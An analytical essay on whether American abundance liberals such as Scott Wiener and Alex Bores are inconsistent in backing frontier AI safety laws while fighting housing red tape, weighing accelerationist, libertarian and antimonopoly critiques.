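# Are abundance liberals inconsistent when they support AI safety rules?

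## Who is accused, and what a charge of inconsistency has to show

Abundance liberals are American liberals who think shortages of housing, energy and other goods come largely from rules and procedures that block supply, and who want government to change those rules. Some of them also support safety laws for the most capable AI models. Critics on two sides call them inconsistent. Accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy AI quickly, and they oppose most AI-specific rules. They say the safety laws contradict the case for building more. Antimonopoly critics see concentrated corporate power as the main cause of scarcity and high prices. They say abundance politics lifts rules for favored industries, including AI.

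The best-known statement of the abundance view is *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Thompson summarizes its diagnosis in *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025). He says that from the New Deal through the 1950s, liberals used government to build houses, roads, bridges and rural power lines. Some of that building did damage, particularly highways, which destroyed poor neighborhoods. In the 1960s and 1970s liberals responded with environmental review laws, such as the National Environmental Policy Act and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), and with new ways for individuals to sue governments and companies. Thompson describes this as a change from "a politics of building to a politics of blocking." He credits that generation with cleaner air and water, but argues that its laws and the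 lawsuits it made possible now obstruct the homes and clean energy that progressives say they want.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularized the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many parties can block or delay a decision that little gets done. Housing in California is the standard example. According to a Mother Jones profile of the state senator Scott Wiener, Los Angeles had about 2.8 million people in the 1970s and zoning that left room for 10.5 million. The city then cut that limit to 4.1 million, and about 3.9 million people live there today. Even where zoning allowed apartments, many California cities required community meetings, where neighbors objected that a building was too big or too small, or had too much parking or too little. Neighbors who lost at the meeting could sue under CEQA. Objectors could stop a project by winning at any one stage.

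The YIMBY movement ("yes in my backyard") grew out of frustration with this system, first in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its early members fought for buildings one at a time. Brian Hanlon, one of the founders, concluded that rich suburbs would never approve enough homes on their own, and in 2017 he began pitching state laws to take away their power to refuse. Much of what YIMBYs have won since consists of rules made by a higher level of government that lower levels and neighbors cannot override.

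Frontier AI safety rules apply to developers of the most capable general AI models, called frontier models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Broadly, the rules require them to write down how they will prevent catastrophic harm and to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. Three state measures recur in the dispute: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024; California's SB 53, which he signed a year later; and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025.

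### Scott Wiener's two records

Wiener is the central case because he wrote both California bills and is the legislator housing advocates most often credit with turning YIMBY ideas into law. He won his state Senate seat in 2016 as an avowed YIMBY, and the first bill he wrote there, SB 35, sped up housing approvals. His SB 827, in 2018, would have forced cities to allow apartment buildings near train stations and major bus lines. Cities, construction unions and tenants' groups objected, and the bill died in its first committee with four yes votes (KQED, *Scott Wiener Wants to Bring Social Housing and YIMBY Mandates to Washington*, 2026), though the fight spread the argument across the state. A companion bill on housing targets did pass. Wiener finally got a version of the transit bill, SB 79, through the Legislature in September 2025, with a one-vote margin in the Senate.

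Over the same period, Newsom vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, writing that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, as Route Fifty reported in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He then convened an expert working group, and Wiener returned with SB 53, which his state Senate office described as writing into law the safety commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

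Wiener ran for Congress on the housing half of this record. His campaign page, *Scott Wiener is the Original Abundance Leader*, lists his housing, energy and transit laws by year, along with housing bills that failed. Its only AI item is CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for AI research, and it does not mention SB 1047. The omission is weak evidence that the bill embarrasses him, since campaign pages leave out a great deal. It is more telling that the page counts as abundance a net neutrality law that AT&T fought and a requirement that health plans cover mental health care on a par with physical care. Both put duties on companies, so even apart from AI, Wiener was not presenting abundance as a program of fewer rules across the board.

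Scott Wiener won the congressional race. His opponent Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, conceded on November 4, 2026, when he led 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Nancy Pelosi, who held the seat, had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

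### Who else fits the description

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, is the next clearest case. He has supported housing more through advocacy than through statutes. In July 2025 he was one of 29 officials who signed a court brief defending City of Yes, a New York City rezoning that the city expects to produce 82,000 homes over 15 years. Opponents had sued to overturn it on environmental review grounds, according to the Brooklyn Borough President's *29 City, State, and Federal Officials Call for Court to Dismiss* (2025). Bores has also called for a land value tax, according to the list of his New York State Assembly press releases. In an interview with the New York Editorial Board, *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), he said that New York needs far more market-rate, affordable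 and public housing, and that Washington should reward states that loosen zoning.

Bores does not fit neatly into one political camp. He ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Abundance NY had endorsed both men in its voter guide (Sway's *Micah C. Lasher*) and said that either would be "an abundance champion." Our Revolution, a group linked to Bernie Sanders, also endorsed Bores, and its page *Alex Bores for Congress in NY 12* highlights public housing and Medicare for All.

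Politicians who write AI safety laws are open to the charge of inconsistency only if they also hold the abundance view of housing and energy. This test applies to Gounardes and to the Illinois legislators Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, whose state passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. Many people hold the abundance view without having written an AI law. Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, signed the same City of Yes brief as Bores, and Resnikoff (2026), in *The Rise of the Socialist YIMBY Mayor*, finds other progressive allies of the cause in Washington, Los Angeles and Seattle.

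### Principle, practice and motive

A charge of inconsistency can mean that someone's reasons conflict, that their actions conflict, or that their stated reasons are not their real ones. People who make the charge often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In a charge of principle, the accuser argues that a person's reason for opposing one rule counts equally against another rule the person supports. Suppose Wiener opposes drawn-out reviews of apartment buildings because they delay things people need. The accuser says AI safety laws also delay things people need. If both statements are true, Wiener has to stop supporting the AI laws, give up the argument about housing, or find a better argument.

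The charge fails if there is a relevant difference between the two cases, meaning one that the original reason depends on. Building materials are not a relevant difference, because nobody objects to zoning on account of them. It would be relevant if a city can refuse a building outright while a developer that has published its safety plan can release its model without asking anyone. Someone who objects to zoning because it allows refusals could then accept the AI law consistently. Whether the laws do leave that choice to the developer depends on their text.

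The dispute depends on what the abundance argument against blocking rules is. On a broad reading, rules slow down useful things and there should be fewer of them, which makes AI safety laws an obvious target. On a narrower reading, the problem is procedures that let a few people stop what many others need, and a law is suspect only if it gives someone that power. Abundance liberals have said things that support both readings. On his campaign page, Wiener blames shortages on leaders who chose "to tolerate delays, to prioritize process," which is broad enough to cover almost any compliance duty. Thompson's argument leaves room for product rules. He told DiResta and colleagues that government can account for pollution in ways that markets cannot, and he praised Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that hurried Covid vaccines into use, because officials picked a goal and then cleared the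 obstacles to it one by one.

Accusers can fairly reply that anyone can escape a counterexample by narrowing the principle after the fact. That reply is weaker against Thompson, who gave the narrow version while explaining housing and clean energy, than against a politician who discovers it only when AI comes up. Someone who accepts uncertain evidence of catastrophe as grounds for regulating AI also has to explain why a neighbor's uncertain fears about a new building deserve less weight. That explanation would have to rest mostly on the size and reach of the possible harm.

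A charge of practice compares what one person does in one place with what the same person does or says in another. Bores faced one in his interview with the New York Editorial Board. Tenants had voted 57% to 43%, on 26% turnout, for a plan to tear down and rebuild two public housing complexes in Chelsea. Bores called the plan good but doubted that the vote had been fair. The journalist Ben Smith answered that people who say they want more housing seem to find some complicated reason why each specific case is different. Bores replied that these were tenants whose own homes would be torn down, whereas the usual objectors are neighbors who want to limit what others build. The distinction is sound, but Bores was still a housing advocate asking for another round of process on a project he liked, so Smith was partly right. Bores was similarly wary of driverless taxis, which he wanted to keep testing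 but did not think were ready for mass deployment in New York. That position is closer to holding a product back until officials are satisfied than anything he said about the RAISE Act.

The practice charge became stronger in September 2026, when Wiener, Bores and the three other legislators urged AI companies to slow down. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to enter an agreement that outside parties would verify, and said that it would not replace government action, according to the California State Senate. The request has no legal force, but Wiener has spent a decade attacking delay and was now asking for it. A defense of his position can no longer rely only on how little the enacted laws require. Voters can learn something about a politician from a charge like this if it is correct, but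 it does not show that the two views are incompatible.

A charge of motive is a claim that someone's stated reason is a cover. Lasher suggested during the primary that Bores would be beholden to the part of the AI industry that was spending millions to elect him (Bedayn, Beaumont and Lodhi, 2026, *NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani 3 for 3 on his 'better Democrats' endorsements*). Bores made a similar charge against the industry donors on the other side, who said they wanted a national framework for AI but, in his view, wanted no regulation at all. Either charge could be true without making the arguments of the accused wrong. A homeowner who opposes an apartment block to protect a view may tell the planning board that the soil is contaminated, and be right. Motive does matter in deciding whether to trust someone to keep a position once it hurts their interests. But a sincere person can still hold principles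 that contradict each other.

### Factions inside the movement

Each of these charges concerns a single person. Critics often combine the views of two people, an abundance writer who wants AI built fast and an abundance politician who wants it regulated, and then call the whole movement inconsistent. The political scientist Steven Teles gives good reasons to reject that argument in *Varieties of Abundance*. He finds that abundance advocates agree that much scarcity is artificial, that established interests bend the rules to keep newcomers out, and that government has lost the capacity to do difficult things well. Beyond these shared beliefs, he distinguishes six factions, which he describes as ideal types and partly as guesses about the future.

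| Faction | What it wants most | Place of AI in its program |
|---|---|---|
| Red Plenty | Large public projects built with union labor | A possible aid to economic planning |
| Cascadian Abundance | Fast decarbonization and dense, electrified cities | None given |
| Liberal Abundance | Growth and effective government through reform of liberal institutions | None given |
| Moderate-Abundance Synthesis | A broad Democratic coalition, with moderate positions on crime and immigration | None given |
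| Abundance Dynamism | Decentralized private innovation with as few permissions as possible | A way to make public servants more productive |
| Dark Abundance | National power, cheap energy and the replacement of failed institutions | American supremacy, through fast private development |

Teles puts Klein and Thompson's book in Liberal Abundance, along with Wiener. He put Saikat Chakrabarti in Red Plenty and expected him to be Wiener's main opponent for Pelosi's seat, but Wiener faced Chan in November. Teles also predicted conflict within the movement between people eager to encourage AI and cryptocurrency and people who think the future lies in physical technology and would restrain some digital products to get there. A Dynamist who opposes SB 53 and a liberal who wrote it can each be consistent, even though they disagree about AI and perhaps about how far markets can govern themselves.

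Wiener holds both views himself, so belonging to a faction cannot reconcile them. The ideas the factions share also provide a standard for judging his AI laws. If abundance means changing rules "to favor market entrants over incumbents," as Teles puts it, then a safety law that protected the largest AI companies from smaller rivals would violate it, whichever faction the law's author belonged to.

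## The charge from accelerationists: safety review is more red tape

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas, has made the fullest case that abundance politics is at odds with most state AI laws. He admires the movement and wants it to go further. In 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation, he wrote in *From Paralysis to Progress* that abundance faced its "inaugural, high-stakes test." He thought the lesson its supporters had drawn from housing was also a reason not to let every state write its own procedures for AI, and he asked whether abundance was "merely good podcast fodder." He challenged the movement's principles without accusing any politician by name.

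### What goes wrong with procedures

Frazier makes four claims about procedure, drawn mostly from housing and infrastructure. One is that procedures favor the people with the most time to use them. Homeowners with something to lose come to a zoning hearing because the building will go up next to them. Most of the young families and workers who would live in it don't know that yet, so officials rarely hear from them.

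He also argues that governments often cannot run the procedures they create. California passed a pioneering consumer privacy law and set up an agency to go with it, but then struggled to get the agency fully working.

Even a procedure that works as designed can defeat its purpose. According to Frazier, a federal environmental impact statement takes an average of three years for certain projects. The money and expertise spent on the statement are then unavailable for the green infrastructure under review. Frazier made the same point about California's high-speed rail line in an earlier essay, *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (2025). The state planned to finish the line by 2020 for $33 billion. The cost has grown to $128 billion, partly because of long environmental reviews, and Californians who might have taken the train are still driving.

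Finally, he claims that delay and uncertainty keep people from starting projects. A housing developer who cannot predict when an approval will come may build in another city, even if the original site was better. This effect is hard to see because nobody records the buildings that were never proposed.

Most abundance liberals would accept all of this about housing. But in nearly all of Frazier's examples, somebody has to approve a project before work can start, and his argument about AI depends on how much that requirement matters.

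### From zoning hearings to AI audits

Frazier lists three AI measures: the audits in New York's RAISE bill, the reporting duties in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and a Vermont proposal for a new state body to oversee AI. He writes that each might look harmless or even prudent alone, but lawmakers who take abundance seriously should adopt "a strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis." He means that compliance work accumulates until it slows AI development to a crawl. Such a presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule. Startups and public-interest projects would suffer most from this work, because they have the least money for lawyers. Some would give up or move away, and larger companies would buy others.

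His four claims do not apply equally well to AI. The claim about who attends hearings applies only if objectors have a hearing or a lawsuit to use, and neither SB 1047 nor RAISE gave them one. Both barred private suits. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a direct reply to Frazier, the law professor Peter Salib praised that restriction for "curtailing the threat of vexatious NIMBY litigation" (Salib, 2025). Organized interests can still shape a law while legislators are writing it, but that is true of every law.

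When a builder needs a permit, an understaffed planning office means months of waiting. An AI developer that only has to publish a plan and file reports doesn't have to wait for approval, but if the AI office is understaffed, nobody there reads the plan or the reports. Weak agencies are therefore a good reason to doubt that the law will make anyone safer, though they give little reason to expect paralysis.

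The claim that process displaces outcomes is the one that fits AI best, and it fits the mildest laws better than the demanding ones. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Semafor). The complaint has some force, because a company can publish an excellent safety plan and still release a dangerous model, and the people who write the plan could have spent that time testing.

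Whether the rules deter anyone depends on who has to follow them. SB 1047 and RAISE covered companies that spent more than $100 million on training, and Salib thought any such company could probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. Leaving California would not have exempted a developer from SB 1047 either. Wiener told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) that the bill applied to everyone who does business in the state, including a company in Miami. Frazier's point about relocation is stronger against Colorado's act, which deals mainly with discrimination in automated decisions such as hiring and reaches many more businesses. Listing that act alongside RAISE makes the cumulative burden on a frontier developer look heavier than RAISE alone would.

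Frazier's own worst case involves a different kind of rule. His earlier essay opens with an imaginary encyclopedia entry from 2034 about a "Great Compute Shortage." After a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of advanced chips, Congress sets aside $750 billion for chip production but requires representatives of five agencies to approve each project unanimously. By 2031 the program has handed out only $50 billion. A university project to forecast severe weather shuts down, and some historians think more people died in the next hurricane season as a result. The board is a small vetocracy, since any one of five officials can stop a factory. An abundance liberal could consistently oppose that board and vote for RAISE. In the same essay, Frazier calls for public computing power for researchers and startups, which Wiener was pursuing through CalCompute.

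AI companies made the comparison with housing too. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, warned Governor Newsom against creating a CEQA "for AI innovation." As Albergotti explained, CEQA also looked like a simple requirement when it became law in 1970. But the request in Lehane's letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), was modest. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He added that the European code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering. A company that offers to meet similar requirements elsewhere is objecting to duplication, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than CEQA.

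### Whether a safety law could pass Frazier's test

Frazier wants AI regulated through rules that define "clear, measurable outcomes" and leave companies to choose how to reach them. He mentions performance standards, assessments that depend on the level of risk, and "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment under looser rules. He also wants a federal framework that could override conflicting state laws.

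The RAISE bill of June 2025 partly met the first of these. As Salib describes it, developers had to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of their models causing disasters that kill over 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could sue developers that failed to comply for $10 million to $30 million. The safeguard requirement specified which disasters to prevent and let each company decide how.

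Frazier opposed the bill anyway, and his *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) called for a more centralized approach. According to Salib, Frazier objected that the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general would have few resources and use them badly, that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, and that there might not be enough independent auditors. Salib replied that most of these complaints "tip easily into fully general objections" that would count against any law.

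Frazier could fairly answer that he asked for measurable outcomes and that "unreasonable risk" is not one. But legislators cannot judge a law against catastrophes by counting catastrophes, because the law is meant to prevent the first one. That leaves them with a hard choice, since critics call a general standard vague and dismiss a list of required steps as process. Fire codes avoid this problem because engineers know how long a wall has to resist a fire. In AI, as Salib notes, nobody yet knows which precautions are best, so lawmakers have some reason to prefer a general standard for now. The audits fit Frazier's test less well, since an audit is a procedure and he doubted that enough people could carry one out.

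Frazier and Wiener are closer on the federal framework than their reputations suggest. Wiener told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that "in an ideal world" the country would have federal AI standards. They disagreed about what states should do in the meantime. Salib sided with the states. In 2025 he saw no sign that Congress would pass a safety law, and he thought a ban on state laws would leave the country with none. By early 2026, the patchwork of state laws that Frazier feared had not appeared, at least for frontier models. New York copied much of the text of its final law from SB 53, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had expected.

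A single federal law with the duties in SB 53 would therefore satisfy much of what Frazier asks for, though he could still call it paperwork. Wiener's congressional platform is harder to reconcile with Frazier's test. Mission Local reported that Wiener wanted third parties to check that developers meet minimum safety standards, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. He also wanted large fines for developers that fail, and court orders to stop them from developing models if they decide they can afford the fines. Under such rules, a shortage of competent auditors could delay a company that had done nothing wrong.

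### Permissionless innovation and liability after the fact

Libertarian critics reach a similar conclusion without relying on the history of housing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation," the idea that people should be free to create new things without prior approval. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he says makes innovators ask "mother, may I" before they try anything. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer called nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution destroyed. Many abundance liberals agree with him about nuclear power. Wiener called some new nuclear technologies "incredibly promising" in an interview with Semafor, *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (Albergotti, 2024).

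Thierer allows an exception for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic." Supporters of AI safety laws worry about engineered pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure, which would be catastrophic and partly irreversible. They and Thierer disagree mainly about how likely and how near these harms are, and better evidence could change minds on either side. But Thierer's conditions are very strict if a harm has to meet all of them, because a legislature has little time to act once a catastrophe is both highly probable and immediate.

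The charge also depends on what counts as asking permission. Thierer defines it as prior approval, and Wiener told Piper that he had rejected a license requirement for SB 1047. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes a wider view in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), arguing that regulators should have to prove a rule necessary and should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. On that view, a duty to write a safety plan is suspect even if nobody has to approve the plan. McCune is at least consistent about construction, since he also complains in the essay about slow permits and outdated nuclear rules. An abundance liberal can object to permits without accepting McCune's wider principle, and most people who dislike zoning still want new medicines tested before pharmacies sell them.

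The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, would rather rely on courts. AEI's *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026) welcomed the movement's attack on procedure and suggested ways to apply it to technology, including deadlines for permits, expiry dates for regulations, and a shift from precautionary rules to liability for actual harm. Liability appeals to people who hate delay because a company can launch its product at once and pays only if the product hurts someone.

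SB 1047 moved in this direction before it reached Newsom. KQED reported that by the final votes, amendments had removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and a new oversight division in the state's technology department. However, liability works badly for the largest harms because a company can only pay what it has. Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation, gives the example of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage with the help of a model from Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion. Anthropic would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage, so liability for the last $4 trillion gives it no extra reason to be careful.

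The Abundance Institute, which is on this side of the debate, is a libertarian-leaning organization whose name does not commit it to Klein and Thompson's program. In a submission to the federal government, the Abundance Institute (2025) asked Washington to "stem the flow of conflicting state laws" and counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February. Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier models.

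### How the technology industry broke with Wiener

Wiener expected a fight over SB 1047, but at first there wasn't one. In February 2024, soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Albergotti pointed out that some accelerationists supported his housing bills and asked whether he talked with them. Wiener said he had assumed accelerationists would "just hate the bill," but they didn't. More people seemed angry about another of his bills, which would have required speed limiters in new cars.

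By July the mood had changed. Piper wrote that Wiener's work on housing and public safety had made him one of the technology industry's favorite legislators, but that SB 1047 had "inspired fury from that same industry." Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator publicly condemned the bill. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reports that Wiener compared the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and admitted that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is." He complained to Lawfare (2024) that some people at Andreessen Horowitz were telling developers the bill would send them to prison, which he called "absolutely false." The claim was exaggerated but had some basis in the text, because the July version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

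The objections Goldman collected were about the bill itself. Opponents said that its language was vague, that it should have regulated the uses of models instead of the models themselves, that it would hurt startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, and that it would help China. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but that this was not one of them. Nobody she quoted accused Wiener of betraying the case for housing. Not all of the opponents were accelerationists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the rules came too early, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

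The most personal of these attacks was Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published in Pirate Wires, a technology publication. Ball asked why an ambitious politician had "chosen to alienate the tech community," arguably the most important interest group for someone who wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress. This comes close to accusing Wiener of betraying political friends, but Ball thought Wiener was all too consistent. He called him an "avowed statist" who could hardly imagine anything good happening without the state, and he traced the housing and AI work to overlapping funders.

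McCune came closer to making the charge a year later, when he described politicians who praise entrepreneurs and then propose rules that shut them out, citing SB 1047 and RAISE as examples. "This isn't just hypocrisy," he wrote. "It's a threat to America's future." But the contradiction he described was between speeches about small business and votes on technology, and he did not mention housing or name Wiener. Frazier's argument would best support the accusation, but he co-hosted a friendly Lawfare interview with Wiener in October 2025 and praised the senator's housing record.

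Some people who liked Wiener's housing bills also supported him on AI. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author calls Wiener "a big YIMBY champion," published an account of the campaign by anonymous supporters of the bill. The industry largely opposed SB 53 too, calling it unnecessary, according to Semafor, although Anthropic endorsed it.

The break was only partial. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had publicly opposed SB 1047, but in March 2026 he joined Wiener at Y Combinator's headquarters to announce SB 1074, a bill to stop the largest technology companies from favoring their own products over those of smaller rivals. In *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech*, Tan explained that he objects to clumsy regulation, monopoly and homeowners who block housing for the same reason: all of them "benefit powerful incumbents." The bill stalled in April after a committee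 split 3–3, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026).

Tan's principle is close to the one Teles finds in every faction of the abundance movement, and it gives a better test of an AI law than the amount of paperwork. Tan himself did not apply the lesson of CEQA very strictly. SB 1074 would have let consumers, businesses and the attorney general sue, and he praised its enforcement for having "real teeth." SB 1047, which he said would have chilled AI development across the state, let only the attorney general sue. If private lawsuits are what made CEQA so destructive, the bill Tan supported resembled it more than the bill he opposed did.

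Accelerationists have been accused of inconsistency too. In his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build," Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen complained about how few homes American cities were building. Two years later, he and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, wrote to officials in Atherton, the very rich California town where they lived, to state their "IMMENSE objection" to zones for multifamily housing, according to Fortune (2022), which cited reporting in The Atlantic. The charge that his conduct was inconsistent is well supported, but it does not address his firm's arguments about AI laws.

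### Opponents of regulation who accept rules for catastrophes

By 2026 Ball was defending a kind of AI regulation himself. He supports state action to manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage from people misusing advanced AI, though he is skeptical that AI itself will set out to kill or enslave anyone. He remains more hostile to regulation than almost anyone in the abundance movement. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that "almost every single idea in AI policy is bad." He opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination, new taxes to protect workers from AI, and pauses in development. He also wants to go well beyond permitting reform and delete entire areas of law that govern the physical world.

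Ball gives four reasons. First, large-scale death and destruction are bad. Second, preventing them is part of national defense, which is a main reason to have a state. Third, companies have too little incentive to prevent damage larger than everything they own. The fourth reason is the one a libertarian might find most persuasive. Once models can serve as weapons, Ball expects the national security agencies to try to take control of them and keep them from the public. He would rather have limited rules now, with private institutions standing between the government and the AI companies, than wait for officials to improvise after an attack.

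Ball's position has changed less since 2024 than it seems. In June 2025, Salib already counted him among the writers who accepted the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk but opposed each actual bill. Ball had attacked SB 1047 for its unelected rule-makers and its effect on open-source models, and both objections are compatible with supporting catastrophic-risk rules in general. By 2026 he also had more evidence of danger, since he could point to AI systems that might help attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants.

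Ball's position is a serious problem for the claim that anyone who wants to build must oppose every AI safety law. Few people are more committed to deregulation, and he sees no contradiction in treating catastrophic risk as a special case. This does not mean he endorses everything Wiener and Bores have done. In September 2026, they signed a letter urging AI companies to slow down, a request much closer to the pauses he rejects.

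Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks accelerationists should accept some rules out of self-interest. In *Failing the Future* (2026), he argued that politicians friendly to technology will need an answer when rivals call for a pause, and that "regulatory nihilism" leaves them without one. He recommended that accelerationists help pass a law that moderates can defend on television, which he expected to include some third-party oversight. He also thought the industry's political donors had chosen the wrong enemy in Bores, whose proposals were "well within what even many in the industry consider acceptable."

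## The charge from the left: rules are lifted for favored industries

Critics on the left expect abundance politics to regulate AI too little. The most persistent are the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies. They think an agenda that removes rules without addressing corporate power will benefit the companies best placed to use it, and that these are now the AI companies. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, and The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, make much the same argument.

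These critics often work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently. The Revolving Door Project supplied The American Prospect with its main investigations of abundance and published a joint report with Open Markets in August 2025.

### Deregulation without an account of power

In November 2024, The American Prospect acknowledged that most progressives share abundance writers' dislike of restrictive residential zoning, but it objected to extending the lesson of housing to energy, environmental law and technology. The magazine described abundance as "neoliberalism repackaged for a post-neoliberal world," meaning a return to the free-market policies that the Biden administration had begun to abandon. It argued that abundance writers overlook powerful companies that keep goods scarce for their own purposes.

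The Revolving Door Project thinks the abundance movement's great weakness is its "credulousness towards capital." When a government drops a review, the companies with the most money and the best lobbyists can take advantage first. A movement that blames procedure for most shortages has trouble explaining why those companies should not. The group says this invites "co-optation," and points to Trump officials who already use the language of energy abundance to promote fossil fuels. It also disputes that procedure is to blame, citing studies that found that understaffing at agencies is the main obstacle to faster federal environmental reviews. If that is right, hiring more staff would speed up the reviews without losing the protection they offer.

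The AI Now Institute applies the argument to AI. The largest AI companies want chips, electricity, public money and quick approvals for data centers, and AI Now calls abundance "a very convenient tool for big AI" to justify its growing demand for energy. It fears that public support will make AI companies too big to fail. It also finds the alliance between these companies and abundance advocates odd, since the companies use up renewable power that the advocates want for everyone else.

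The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* gives the fullest version of the charge. It quotes Austin Ahlman of Open Markets, who thinks Silicon Valley's leaders see abundance as an "easy vehicle" for building AI infrastructure "without any democratic discipline or oversight." Much of the article is about disputes over data centers, in which residents rely on the same hearings and lawsuits that abundance writers want to limit. But it concedes that there is "nothing inherent to abundance thought" that requires enthusiasm for AI.

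These critics claim that the movement is selective in practice, not that its ideas contradict each other. They say it attacks rules that bother the industries that it likes and that fund it. This conflicts with the charge from accelerationists, who complain that people like Wiener regulate AI when their principles forbid it. Both charges could still be true, even of one politician who was strict about AI models and lax about data centers. But critics who say that abundance liberals protect the AI industry have to explain SB 1047, which much of that industry fought.

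### What abundance writers have said about AI

The Revolving Door Project argues that the abundance agenda would be a boon to the AI industry, and offers as proof a collection of statements about AI by leading abundance writers and groups. Thompson said on the Possible podcast that the country needs many more data centers, and hoped AI's demand for power could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy." The Institute for Progress, a think tank that co-hosted the movement's 2024 conference, wanted the federal government to "radically reduce timelines for environmental permitting" so that companies could build giant computing clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the movement's right, told a House committee that environmental review had held back the power and infrastructure that data centers need.

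These quotations are good evidence that prominent abundance groups want AI infrastructure built faster, but no group quoted asks a legislature to exempt AI models from safety rules. In one of them, Inclusive Abundance, which organizes the movement's groups, instead endorsed more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to strengthen the government's ability to deal with AI.

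Klein's aim was broader than permits. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), he repeatedly told interviewers that he wanted to repair a "dysfunctional" relationship between liberals and technology. The opening scene of *Abundance* imagines a future in which AI has shortened the working week without cutting pay, and everyone shares the profits because AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity." The Revolving Door Project finds this naive, and it may be. Sharing the profits with everyone is also an odd promise to make to an industry one is trying to please, and the group joked that the passage might be a hidden argument for nationalizing the technology companies.

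Marshall Kosloff, who emceed the Abundance 2025 conference, has given evidence for both sides. At WelcomeFest, a gathering of centrist Democrats, he said that Klein had written his part of the book to bring progressives and Silicon Valley back together, and Thompson nodded. On a podcast, Kosloff recalled being asked for the abundance position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that." His guest, Ahlman, replied that this was "nowhere close to where the status quo is."

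The evidence supports Ahlman. According to The New Republic, the Abundance 2025 schedule had as many sessions on AI as on housing, and Inclusive Abundance named AI one of its five core policy areas while leaving out transit. Kosloff may have been describing what he wanted the movement to do. But a movement can spend a lot of time on AI without agreeing on how to regulate it, and the conference schedule does not show what the speakers wanted.

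### The movement's donors

At the same conference, Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors technological solutions to environmental problems, denied that donors had created the movement. "Abundance is bottom-up," he said, and its members "found each other." The New Republic answered that a bottom-up movement has a mass membership, and that his own list of who was in the room, which included think tanks, philanthropists and investors, described a campaign by elites.

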